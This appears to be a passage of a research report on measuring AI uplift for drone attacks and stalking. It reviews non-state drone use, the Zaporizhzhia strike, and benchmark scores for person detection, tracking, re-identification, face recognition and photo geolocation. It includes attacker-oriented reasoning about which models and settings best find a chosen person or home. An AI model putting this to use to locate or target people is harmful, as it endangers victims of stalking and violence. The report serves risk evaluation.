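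Two other recent plots also ended before an attack. In November 2024, police arrested an American accelerationist, who hoped to hasten the collapse of society, as he was preparing to fly an explosive drone into a Tennessee power station. A year later, police in Queensland arrested seven people who had 20 kilograms of explosive material and a bomb mounted on a drone. The suspects in both cases had already obtained a drone and explosives, so lack of access did not stop them.

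Experts differ on whether plotters are becoming less skilled. Peterson observes that the earliest American plots with links to Islamic State involved serving or former soldiers, while more recent plotters have tended to be younger and less trained. Dass stresses that the suspects in the Belgian case included a cybersecurity student, and that a British man convicted of building a drone for Islamic State was studying for an engineering doctorate. Both could be right, since interest may be spreading to novices while the few who build something are still technically trained, but there have been too few arrests to tell. Police are also more likely to catch people who talk openly or buy conspicuous supplies, so foiled plots probably make attackers look less competent than they are.

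### What the counts include

ACLED found that 469 non-state groups had used drones in attacks at least once in the five years to 2025, and that 58 of them did so for the first time in 2025. A group that used a drone once counts the same as one that uses them every week, and these figures don't measure how many attacks succeeded.

Counts of drone attacks depend heavily on how events are coded. Under ACLED's guidance on air and drone strikes (2026), all strikes by the same actor on the same day in the same location count as one event. Ten drones that one group uses to hit a town in a day are therefore one event, while five drones that hit five neighbourhoods of a city are five events if ACLED codes each neighbourhood as a separate location. If a drone drops explosives during a gunfight, ACLED classes the whole event as a battle. It puts intercepted attacks in another category. It records the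 type of drone only in free-text notes, and only when a source mentions it, so nobody can use the air and drone strike category to count attacks with automated perception or attempts on a chosen person.

These choices help to explain why figures for the same region vary so much.

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lyammouri and Milnes | Drone incidents involving any armed group in seven African countries, September 2023 to July 2026 | 245 |
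| The Guardian | Cases of drone violence in the Sahel involving JNIM over three years | More than 100 |
| Channel Africa | JNIM drone strikes in Burkina Faso and Mali since 2023 | At least 69 |
| ADF Magazine | Insurgent drone attacks across Africa in 2025 | Nearly 60 |

The figure of 69 strikes that Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa* attributes to ACLED covers only one group in two countries. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) gives the broader total for JNIM. It also reports 16 drone incidents involving Islamic State's West Africa Province, of which ten were attacks and six were surveillance or intelligence-gathering. Counting all 16 as attacks would overstate the number of attacks by 60 per cent. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, found that attacks had nearly tripled in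 a year.

Counts of drone attacks in Colombia also differ. ACLED counted 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted 61 and 333. The ministry's figures may be higher partly because ACLED groups strikes together. Attacks clearly increased, roughly fourfold by ACLED's count and more than fivefold by the ministry's, but the actual number is uncertain.

Conflict datasets record more events in places with many observers. ACLED has recorded over 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups in Myanmar since 2021, but a stalker who flies a drone past someone's window may not appear in any conflict dataset. The data that evaluators are most likely to consult therefore include almost no cases of stalking by abusive ex-partners.

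### How groups acquire drone skills

Dass distinguishes a group's internal reasons for adopting drones from the outside conditions that make it possible. A leader has to want drones, and the group needs money, technical staff and somewhere to practise. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, for example, adopted drones in 2023 under a leader who hoped to revive its image. The branch got them with help from the Houthis, despite the two groups' religious differences. Pressure from a stronger enemy can also push a group to experiment.

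Dass considers the transfer of knowledge the most important outside condition, and it often means sending people. In late 2024 Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to the Lake Chad basin to teach its fighters there. Drone specialists from that region later went to the Sahel and probably supported the attack on Niamey's airport. However, Serwat (2026), in *Reported drone use in the Niamey airport attack is the first-ever*, found that reports conflict on whether drones delivered explosives in that attack.

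Written instructions seem to be a poor substitute for a trainer. Peterson studied manuals that Islamic State supporters have published for lone attackers, and concluded that they lower the barrier to entry but leave a gap between intent and capability. The manuals deal with preparation and don't teach readers how to carry out an operation. An AI agent might matter here because it can answer questions and correct mistakes as a trainer would. But it can't provide territory, money or flying practice, so a lone attacker would still face those obstacles.

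### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station. Its software then picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise, but the drone hit a wall before it got there. A state carried out this attack, and the software was targeting equipment rather than any of the people who died.

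Ukrainian investigators had several reasons to think that no pilot was involved. The drones used in these attacks had cameras but no antennas for a link to an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal drone transmitted no radio signals. An onboard computer contained pictures of the terrain and code indicating which objects the software would look for. However, the investigators work for one side in the war, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the published photographs don't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Reporters did see the remains of two others, and the manufacturer identified the computers inside from photographs. The evidence for autonomy is therefore strong for this type of drone and somewhat weaker for the fatal one.

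Summaries of the strike have overstated what the drone's software did. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) goes no further than that claim and explains that the drone missed its target. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that includes an AI-written summary of the strike. That summary, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), says the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". In fact, people selected the petrol station as the target, and the drone struck a wall instead. A dataset built from such summaries would wrongly record that the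 software chose the target.

The strike shows that the computer is not much of a barrier for non-state actors, since it costs a few hundred dollars and is widely available from resellers. It is much weaker evidence about whether a drone could find a chosen person, because propane tanks look alike and stay in one place, whereas people move about, change their clothes and resemble strangers. Software that recognises categories would therefore be more useful for hitting a type of building or vehicle than for hurting one individual.

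Russia also had resources that few armed groups have. It had been testing such drones in waves in Zaporizhzhia since May and could absorb the losses while it learned. It also removed the pilot partly for a military reason, since drone pilots have become prime targets in Ukraine. A lone attacker in a peaceful city has less reason to replace a human pilot with software that may crash the drone.

### How fast state techniques spread

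Paterson and Khalil write that domestic extremists won't be able to match battlefield-grade capabilities, and that autonomous navigation takes advanced coding, testing facilities and specialist knowledge. Yet the same brief lists AI-assisted navigation among the easily available technologies that are lowering barriers. These statements can both be true if the first refers to building a system that chooses its own route and target, which is much harder than buying a drone with built-in assistance, as anyone can do.

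Lyammouri and Milnes write that the delay before one armed group in the Sahel copies another's capability has fallen to as little as two months. They believe that a group is usually preparing its next step before the public sees the current one. Dass adds that some equipment first used in the war in Ukraine has already reached the region. In Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026), analysts call AI and drones "force multipliers" for terrorists but do not estimate how large the effect is.

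Dass cites other researchers who think that terrorist drone use changes in bursts. One group finds something that works, others imitate it, and then little happens for years. If these researchers are right, a quiet period is a poor basis for predicting what comes next. JNIM's lack of progress since mid-2025 could mean that it has reached its limit or that it is waiting for something worth copying.

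Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides consider different actors. The cases of fast adoption involve groups that hold territory, receive trainers and mostly copy equipment and piloting. The forecast of slow adoption is about individuals in countries with working police forces, and about software. Its weakest assumption is that coding skill will remain scarce, since the Project Pilot tests suggest that AI agents can already do some of the programming. Testing facilities and spare drones are harder to replace than coding skill. Well-supplied armed groups therefore seem likely to get autonomous techniques first, and lone attackers seem likely to get them mainly when somebody packages them in a product or a finished program.

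### Why missing evidence of AI use is weak evidence of absence

Automated perception has not been documented in these non-state cases, perhaps because attackers don't use it, or perhaps because nobody has noticed. An explosion often destroys the computer that would show whether a drone used it. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had drones that failed to explode and a computer with no encryption, and the details still took seven weeks to become public. A police force with one damaged drone may have neither the evidence nor a reason to look for such software.

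Footage of a drone following a target can look the same whether a pilot or a program is steering, so video is not much help in telling which it was. Lyammouri and Milnes describe FLA footage in which operators adjust "the lock" to hit a moving target a second time. They treat this as a sign of the operators' skill, but "lock" could also describe software that keeps tracking a target after a person has chosen it.

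AI use before an attack is even harder to detect. If an attacker used AI to search photographs and work out where a victim lived, the search would leave no trace in the drone's wreckage. AI companies may notice such a search on their own services, but not one run with downloaded weights.

The absence of documented cases is much stronger evidence against widespread use of automated perception than against occasional use. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers used it in 10 of 100 attacks, and that each use had a 5 per cent chance of being discovered and published. The chance that no case would become public is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If attackers had used it in 50 of the 100 attacks, that chance would fall to about 8 per cent.

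Claims that groups do use AI need the same care. In *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*, a February 2026 Al Jazeera article reposted by Dutch Caribbean News, Lyammouri says that offline AI tools are speeding up the adoption of drones in the Sahel and that groups also use the tools to produce training material and press releases. He doesn't link the tools to a particular attack, and the study he co-wrote five months later attributes the groups' progress to trained pilots and practice. His remark is a good reason to check recovered drones and laptops for perception software, but it doesn't establish that any group has used such software to choose or follow a victim.

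## Testing detection, tracking and re-identification

Evaluators can learn little about automated perception from attack records, so they have to test the models themselves. The easiest way is to run them on a public benchmark, a fixed set of images or videos for which people have supplied the correct answers. Benchmarks are inexpensive and repeatable, but each score is an average over footage that someone else chose, and it may not reflect the failures that matter most when finding one particular person.

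### Detection

The scoring program checks whether each of the detector's boxes is close enough to the correct one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. If the detector's box around a person is the right size but half a width too far to the left, the two boxes share half a box and cover one and a half, so the IoU is 1/3. Many benchmarks require at least 0.5, so they would count this person as missed, although anyone looking at the picture would agree that the detector had found them.

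Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's performance over a set of images. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right. In the simplest version of AP, the program sorts the boxes from most to least confident, calculates the precision so far at each correct box, and averages these values over all the people in the images, counting zero for anyone the detector missed. Suppose there are four people and the detector returns five boxes that, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The precision is 1 at the first correct box, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and the fourth person adds a zero. The AP is 2.75/4, or about 69 per cent.

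AP doesn't measure which people the detector missed. A detector that misses people at random can have the same AP as one that finds everybody nearby and nobody far away. A score on clear daytime photographs also doesn't carry over to harder images, such as the night-time drone pictures in which a detector found 2 of 759 people. Picking out one particular person is harder still. *A-PAIR* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 22,137 samples for finding a person from a written description in paired ground and aerial images. A good score for detecting people in general would not guarantee a good score on this benchmark.

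The scoring program can also be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) found an error in the official code for JRDB, a benchmark of pedestrians recorded by a mobile robot on a university campus. When the code compared two three-dimensional boxes, it used the height of a box enclosing both instead of the height of their overlap. This inflated the IoU and the tracking scores that depend on it, so results from the corrected code are not comparable with the public leaderboard.

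### Tracking

IDF1, one of the two main measures of tracking, pairs each real person with a single track for the whole video, choosing the pairs that give the best total:

*IDF1 = IDTP / (IDTP + ½ IDFN + ½ IDFP)*

IDTP is the number of boxes that match under this pairing, IDFN the number of times a person lacks a box from their own track, and IDFP the number of boxes that don't lie on their track's own person. The other measure, higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA), combines finding people with labelling them consistently:

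*HOTA = √(detection accuracy × association accuracy)*

The program calculates this at 19 IoU thresholds and averages the results. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes IDF1 as biased towards labelling and HOTA as more balanced.

In a hypothetical clip, a walker is visible for 100 frames and the tracker's boxes are perfect, but the walker has a new label from frame 61, after somebody crosses in front. IDF1 counts only the longer stretch as correct, so it is 60/(60 + 20 + 20), or 60 per cent. Detection accuracy is 100 per cent. For association accuracy, the first 60 boxes score 0.6 each, because their label covers 60 per cent of the walker's frames, and the other 40 score 0.4 each, for an average of 52 per cent. HOTA is the square root of 1 × 0.52, or 72 per cent. Neither score shows that anyone relying on the first label would have lost the walker at frame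 61.

*GateMOT* (2026) reports that its new tracker scored 63.3 HOTA and 77.9 IDF1 on MOT17, a set of street videos, and 62.8 and 77.3 on MOT20, which has extremely crowded scenes. On SportsMOT, where athletes wear similar uniforms, it scored 76.3 and 79.0. MOT17 and MOT20 also differ in ways other than crowding, such as how the camera moves, so their similar scores don't show that crowding has little effect. Similar clothing can also make tracking harder. *Beyond the Image Plane* (2026) notes that in videos of group dancing, appearance is often a weak clue to who is who, so a tracker has to rely more on movement.

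Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados designed tests that isolate particular failures. They gave six open-source trackers and one of their own the same detections from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The HOTA scores were all between 24 and 30 per cent, but the trackers differed far more when the detector missed somebody for a full second. SimpleTrack kept the right position and identity throughout that second in 45 per cent of cases, and the researchers' own tracker did so in 37 per cent. The other five did so in less than 1 per cent.

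Some of those five were much better at finding people again after losing them. Fast-Poly almost never kept track of a person through a half-second gap, but it gave the person the same label afterwards in 79 per cent of cases. That would be good enough for someone reviewing a recording, though perhaps not for a machine that has to keep following someone. Having other people nearby caused fewer failures than gaps did, and those failures happened mainly when people were very close together. Crowds also slowed several trackers to fewer than ten updates a second on a small onboard computer, but HOTA doesn't measure speed. These figures are for lidar and may not hold for ordinary cameras.

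### Re-identification

Researchers usually report two scores for re-identification. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result shows the right person. Mean average precision (mAP) is higher when a model ranks all the pictures of that person near the top. Researchers calculate an average precision (AP) for each search, in the same way as for detection, and then average over searches. If a collection contains four pictures of the person and they come 1st, 2nd, 5th and 10th, the search counts as a success for rank-1 accuracy, but its AP is (1 + 1 + 3/5 + 4/10)/4, or 75 per cent. In detection, mAP usually means an average over types of object, so mAP scores from the two fields aren't comparable.

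Both scores depend on how many people the model has to choose between. Market-1501, a standard benchmark, has 751 people in its test collection, according to *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025). Ranking the right person first among 751 people is much easier than doing so among everyone in a city.

Re-identification is harder from aerial views. *VReID-XFD* (Hambarde, Proença et al., 2026) describes a competition in which ten teams matched drone footage with footage from the ground. The 371 people in the dataset appeared in different outfits, and the drones flew at heights from about 6 to 120 metres. When the search started from drone footage, the best team achieved 37.8 per cent rank-1 accuracy and 43.9 per cent mAP. When it started from ground footage, the same team's rank-1 accuracy was 69.7 per cent, but its mAP was only 35.4 per cent. This is probably because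 each person appears in many drone clips, and one easy clip is enough for a correct rank-1 match, whereas mAP also counts the hard ones. The highest of these four figures is nearly twice the lowest, so a report that quoted only one could make the technology look much better or worse than the full results do.

Altitude made the most difference. For searches from drone footage to ground footage, the average mAP across teams was 33 per cent at low altitude and 18 per cent at the highest. Camera angle mattered less, with averages of 29 per cent for slanted views and 26 per cent for views from directly overhead. Hambarde and colleagues expect only 10 to 15 per cent when high altitude, an overhead view and long distance are combined. They don't break the results down by clothing, so how much it contributes to the difficulty is unknown.

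A model with a low score may still do as well as a person. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of ten years of research, notes that identifying people from aerial footage is very hard even for humans. An evaluator measuring uplift would want human scores on the same footage, but these benchmarks rarely include them.

### Face recognition

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between pictures of two different people that a system accepts as a match. The true match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it accepts. Both depend on the threshold, the similarity score above which the system declares a match. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a true match rate is meaningful only alongside the false match rate at the same threshold.

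The best face recognition algorithms make very few errors on good photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known independent tests. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, an undated page from a company that sells face recognition, quotes a NIST test on 12 million police mugshots. The best algorithm missed 0.12 per cent of the people it should have found, at a setting where 0.3 per cent of searches for people outside the collection produced a false match. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, announced in August that it had come first in most scenarios of NIST's latest test, and that its errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs had fallen by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry. Companies submit such algorithms to NIST in a form that protects their intellectual property, so the results are better evidence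 about the systems governments can buy than about the open models a stalker could download.

Face recognition now works much better on video of people who are not posing. *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. The share of people missed fell from 35 to 5 per cent in a passenger concourse and from 62 to 20 per cent in television footage of celebrities, whose heads are often turned. In separate tests with long lenses and cooperative subjects, recognition was possible at 300 metres even when warm air distorted the picture, but it became much less accurate at 650 metres and beyond.

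But distance alone is a poor guide to accuracy. *GaitFace* (Komaty, Luevano and colleagues, 2026) tested four face recognition models on 70 volunteers about 100 metres away. With sharp images from a zoom lens, the models missed 0.4 to 2.5 per cent of true matches, depending on the model and settings. Without zoom, faces were only about 20 pixels across, and the best true match rate from ground level was around 80 per cent. From a third-floor camera, the models did little better than guessing. At the threshold where false matches and misses were equally common, both rates were 37 to 44 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The study set the thresholds for the sharp images and the ground-level tests on a different dataset, so the false match rate on its own footage could have been higher or lower than intended.

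Recognising people by their walk did not solve the problem. Even when volunteers walked normally, the best gait model ranked the right person first in 29 per cent of searches on average. Most gait models did somewhat worse when volunteers changed jackets. The volunteers walked in sun, wind and rain, but Komaty and colleagues didn't score each kind of weather separately, so the effect of rain is unclear. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, helped fund the work.

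Despite such results, a blurred picture may not protect the person in it. *TransFIRA+* (2026) found that current models could still recognise the people in many frames of long-range surveillance footage that looked badly degraded.

### Searches for someone who may not be there

Most academic tests of face search assume that the person being searched for is in the collection, as *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) points out. Police have made false arrests because the top-ranked face belonged to somebody else and the real suspect wasn't in the collection. An "open-set" test also requires the system to reject searches for people who aren't in the collection. Its two error rates are the share of searches for absent people that return somebody and the share of searches for people in the collection that miss them.

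A model can rank people well and still be bad at rejecting strangers, meaning people who are not in its database. Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues (2026) tested several models on three benchmarks in which people change clothes, in *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification*. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes FarSight, a long-range system that combines face, gait and body shape. In the table, "missed" is the share of people the system failed to identify when its threshold allowed false matches in 1 per cent of searches for strangers. Rank-20 is the share of searches in which the right person was among the top twenty results.

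| System | Benchmark | Ranking accuracy | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace (face) | CCVID | 94.0% rank-1 | 13.0% |
| AdaFace (face) | LTCC | 18.5% rank-1 | 99.8% |
| CLIP-ReID (body) | LTCC | 76.7% rank-1 | 42.0% |
| CLIP-ReID (body) | MEVID | 69.9% rank-1 | 49.7% |
| FarSight (gait only) | BRIAR | 93.2% rank-20 | 75.9% |
| FarSight (all three) | BRIAR | 95.5% rank-20 | 44.9% |

The first two rows are for the same face model, which went from excellent to nearly useless when the footage changed. Yao and colleagues' own method of combining models reduced the misses on LTCC to about 29 per cent, but the standard deviation between trials was 21 points, partly because the test includes only 75 people. FarSight's developers report that NIST tested the system independently with a different collection of reference pictures. FarSight missed 32 per cent in that test, while the three other systems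 missed 53 to 66 per cent.

The threshold is difficult to set in advance. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) explains that the best value changes with the software, the setting and the population, so users have to work it out again for each place. Someone who downloads a model and keeps its default threshold may get many more false matches than the published rate suggests.

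### A base-rate example

Even a low false match rate can produce mostly wrong alerts when almost everyone scanned is a stranger. Suppose a camera scans 5,000 passers-by, one of whom is the person sought. If the system has a false match rate of 0.1 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of recognising that person, it will produce about five false alerts on average and at most one correct one.

- Expected false alerts: 4,999 × 0.001 ≈ 5
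- Expected true alerts: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- Share of alerts that are right: 0.9 / (5 + 0.9) ≈ 15 per cent

This assumes that the person walks past. If the chance of that is 1 in 10, the expected number of true alerts falls to 0.09 and fewer than 2 per cent of alerts are correct.

Such numbers can rule out the software for an organisation that is held accountable for its mistakes. Hom and colleagues cite the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission, which banned the company from using the technology for five years. An abusive ex-partner has no regulator to worry about. The software has reduced 5,000 faces to about six, and because the ex-partner knows the victim's face, they can dismiss the wrong ones at a glance.

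An attacker who doesn't mind hurting strangers may not even check whether an alert is correct. Only 15 per cent of alerts are, but the intended victim still has just a 10 per cent chance of escaping notice. If the attacker acts on every alert, the false ones put five more people in danger without making the intended victim any safer.

### Re-identification that nobody intended

Evaluators may also have to test models that were not built to recognize people. Police use image search to find every appearance of a particular car or bag in hours of footage. In *Emergent AI Surveillance*, Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (October 2025) asked whether a model trained for this kind of search could also re-identify people if there were no people in its training images.

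Researchers built two training sets from YouTube videos, each with about 93,000 images of some 3,300 objects. More than half of the objects in one set were people, and the researchers removed every person from the other. They trained four kinds of model on each set and used them to search for people in test videos. The best model, EVA-02, reached 89.7 per cent mAP after training with people and 87.2 per cent after training without them. The other three scored between 1.9 and 3.4 points lower when trained without people. Features that help tell one bag or animal from another apparently also help tell people apart.

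All four models had already learned from other large image collections, which may well have included people, so Nguyen and colleagues also trained one of them, CLIP, from scratch on the set without people. It still reached 78.4 per cent, which is the cleanest evidence for the claim. The YouTube clips were fairly easy, and on two standard re-identification benchmarks with low-resolution images, EVA-02 reached only 26 to 35 per cent after training without people. In all of these tests the researchers supplied accurate outlines of each person, which a real system would have to produce automatically.

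They then tried two ways to suppress the ability, using only CLIP. "Index exclusion" runs a detector over the footage and leaves anything it labels as a person out of the searchable collection. "Confusion loss" penalises the model during training whenever it gives similar descriptions to two pictures of the same person. This method requires training on pictures of people.

| Safeguard | mAP for people | mAP for other objects |
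|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Index exclusion | 4.4% | 89.0% |
| Confusion loss | 10.6% | 82.8% |
| Both | 1.7% | 82.0% |

Index exclusion had almost no effect on ordinary use, and combining it with confusion loss nearly eliminated the ability on this test. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless call the protection incomplete because they restored some of the ability. Index exclusion also fails for anyone whom the detector mistakes for an object, and detectors may make that mistake more often for some demographic groups. It doesn't protect open weights, because it is part of the search system and not the model that people download. The effect of confusion loss is in the weights themselves, but the researchers didn't test whether it survives further training. Evaluators therefore need to test what a model can do with pictures of people, whatever its developer built it for. Tests or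 rules based on a model's intended purpose would miss this ability.

### Using component scores to judge uplift

Component scores are most useful for comparing a new model with an older one on the same footage. On its developers' own test, FarSight missed 45 per cent of people in open-set searches, compared with 79 per cent for its previous version. That large gain at one step does not necessarily make it much easier to track and target people.

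Scores can also show that a new model adds little or nothing to what attackers can already do. If the best available models do little better than guessing at recognising faces from a certain camera, a new model with the same result adds nothing at that step for that camera. If old and new models both find nearly everyone, the new one adds little, and an attacker who still fails is probably failing at another step. Both conclusions hold only for conditions like those in the test. The face model's fall from 94 to 18.5 per cent between two benchmarks shows how much scores can change from one test to another.

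Evaluators should choose a score that reflects how an attacker would use the system. An attacker willing to look through twenty pictures needs only a good rank-20 result, and FarSight would include the right person among them 95.5 per cent of the time. The open-set result matters if the attacker wants to identify people without human review, and in that case FarSight would miss 45 per cent of the people sought. An evaluator who reports only the open-set result would underestimate how useful the system is to an attacker willing to check the pictures.

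Multiplying the scores of several components does not reliably predict how well they work together, because one poor image can make them all fail at once and a person can correct some of their mistakes. Only a test of the whole task can measure their combined performance. The scores also lack a baseline. Researchers could start to build one by asking volunteers to search the benchmark footage by eye, or with the tools already on their phones, and recording their accuracy and the time they take. If the volunteers nearly match the new model, an expensive trial of that component is probably unnecessary.

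## Testing how well AI locates people from photos and posts

The tests in the last section all started from footage in which the person might appear, but an attacker who doesn't know the victim's city can't tell whose cameras to search. A selfie or a week of posts may narrow down the location. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can now estimate where a photo was taken, often without special training.

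This is also the step where AI can best be compared with humans. Players of GeoGuessr, an online game, look at Google Street View scenes and mark their guesses on a map, so there is a long record of scored guesses by people of known skill, which re-identification lacks. Crowd workers can attempt the same task for a small fee, and some investigative journalists do it as part of their job.

### How the tests work

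Phones often store coordinates in a photo's file, so evaluators first remove this metadata. They then ask the model for a location and measure the distance over the Earth's surface between its guess and the true location. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of guesses within 1, 25, 200 and 750 km, which roughly correspond to the correct street, city, region and country. Many studies also report the median distance.

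Median error and the share of photos placed within 1 km can rank models differently. Suppose two models each guess the locations of five photos. The first misses by 0.3, 0.6, 400, 900 and 2,000 km, and the second by 5, 20, 30, 60 and 90 km. The second has a lower median error, 30 km against 400 km, but only the first places any photos within 1 km, with two. A journalist who wants to know a photo's region would prefer the second model, but a stalker might prefer the first if they can tell which of its guesses are good.

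Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compared how accurately the company's Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, located 6,000 photos. Their median errors were nearly identical, at 384 km for Sonnet 5 and 385 km for Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 placed 16.7 per cent of the photos within 1 km of their true location, compared with 9.9 per cent for Sonnet 5.

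A guess that is accurate to within 1 km doesn't identify an address. A circle of that radius covers 3.1 square kilometres, which would contain nearly 16,000 people in a city with 5,000 residents per square kilometre. The guess also only shows where the photo was taken, which may be useless if the person was on holiday but very useful if they were in their own garden.

### DoxBench

Most early tests used landmarks and street scenes, so their results are a poor guide to how well AI locates the photos people post of themselves. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) built DoxBench to fill this gap and described it in *Doxing via the Lens*. They took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California and staged more than 100 scenes to look like ordinary social media posts. They defined three levels of privacy risk. Level 1 photos show an identifiable person away from home, level 2 photos show a home or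 its immediate surroundings but no identifiable person, and level 3 photos show both. The benchmark has six categories: level 2, levels 1 and 3 each split into selfies and other pictures, and photos where the location is visible only in a reflection.

Luo and colleagues tested 13 models, counting two Claude models twice because they ran each with and without extended reasoning. For comparison, they recruited 268 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The recruits had less than six months' experience of geolocation and could search the internet. The table gives some results for a single guess per photo. Its last column uses 564 metres because California's privacy law treats a location within that radius as precise.

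| Who guessed | Photos answered | Median error on answered photos | Share of all photos within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open weights) | 88.8% | 30.9 km | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 (without extended reasoning) | 24.0% | 30.0 km | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

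GPT-4o has by far the lowest median error in the table, but that measure leaves out unanswered photos, and GPT-4o answered only about one in eight. Counting all the photos, it precisely located no more of them than the crowd workers did. All 13 entries had a lower median error than the workers, but only eight placed a larger share of photos within 564 metres of the correct location.

Only four beat them on GLARE, a score that Luo and colleagues devised to combine accuracy with willingness to answer:

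*GLARE = 100 × [H + r × log₂(A / (π × median error × mean error))]*

Here *r* is the share of photos answered and *A* is the Earth's land area, so the logarithm measures how far the guesses narrow down the possible area. *H* depends only on *r* and is largest when a model answers exactly half of the photos, which seems an odd thing to reward. But it adds at most 100 points, which is small compared with the workers' score of 1,310. By this measure, the claim that most of the models outperform non-experts doesn't hold.

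The models did worst on the photos that matter most for safety. Luo and colleagues treat a revealed home as a persistent risk and a revealed outing as a transient one. The average share of photos the models placed within 564 metres of the true location fell by 11.1 percentage points from level 1 to level 2 and by another 2.8 points at level 3. The share for reflections was 3.5 per cent. An average over the whole benchmark therefore overstates how well the models find homes.

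Refusals also make results go out of date quickly. On a subset of the same photos, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered 70 per cent and placed 23 per cent within 1 km. The paper is mainly about a defence that slightly alters photos before their owners post them. With this defence, the share placed within 1 km fell to zero for Opus 4.5 and to between 0 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.

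### Easy photos and reluctant models

The kind of photo can matter more than the choice of model. Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on four sets of images. The best model, GPT-4.1, placed 61 per cent of social-media-style photos within 1 km, and the best open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-72B, placed 36 per cent. GPT-4.1 placed 19 to 23 per cent within 1 km on two sets of photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. It placed only 11.6 per cent of street views from around the world within 100 km. About 85 per cent of the social-media-style photos contained text, such as a sign, which probably explains much of the difference.

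Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, a report from the same AISI-funded research project, warns of stalking, covert surveillance and threats to women, and of people staying away from protests for fear of being located. In tests by the group's research partners, the best model failed on most street views and on about two in five of the easiest photos. These results don't support the group's summary of the report, which says that models can determine the location of "any given photo" with striking accuracy. The warning about ordinary people's posts is better founded, because models do well on those photos.

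A model can also score poorly because it refuses to answer. OpenAI's o3 named the right city more often than any other model that Grainge and colleagues tested, but it placed only 37 per cent of the social-media-style photos within 1 km of their true location. On average, it gave no usable answer for a third of the images. Evaluators measuring a model's capability should therefore report refusals separately from wrong answers.

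*Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge when to withhold a photo's location. People labelled 1,200 photos according to whether a model should give the exact location, give only the city or country, or hold back. For example, a model might give the exact location of a tourist's photo of a famous landmark but hold back on a photo of protesters. The researchers then asked 14 models simple questions about where the photos came from. The best model matched the human labels 49.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for choosing at random.

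GPT-5 gave too much detail for 47.6 per cent of the photos and too little for 7.1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 gave too much for 11.5 per cent and too little for 39.2 per cent. The two matched the human labels about equally often, so a single accuracy figure would not show this difference, which matters to someone trying not to be found. The labels follow the researchers' guidelines, and the people in the photos might have disagreed about how much detail was too much.

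### Bellingcat's repeated trials

Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group that often works out where pictures come from, has run this kind of test several times. Chatbots struggled in 2023. In June 2025 the group gave 20 models 25 of its own holiday photos and compared their answers with results from Google Lens, a tool that searches the web for similar pictures. Three ChatGPT models beat Lens, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that the margin was small and that the other models did worse than Lens. It also notes that press coverage two months earlier had called ChatGPT's ability "scary". Bellingcat's account was calmer largely because it compared the models with an existing tool.

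The group repeated the trial two months later with 24 models, leaving out five photos it had already published and scoring each answer from 0 to 10. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a Bellingcat article reposted by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), reports that Google's AI Mode did best. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model that had won in June. AI Mode was the only model to name the right town for a photo of a Dutch beach with a Ferris wheel, while two versions of GPT-5 chose France.

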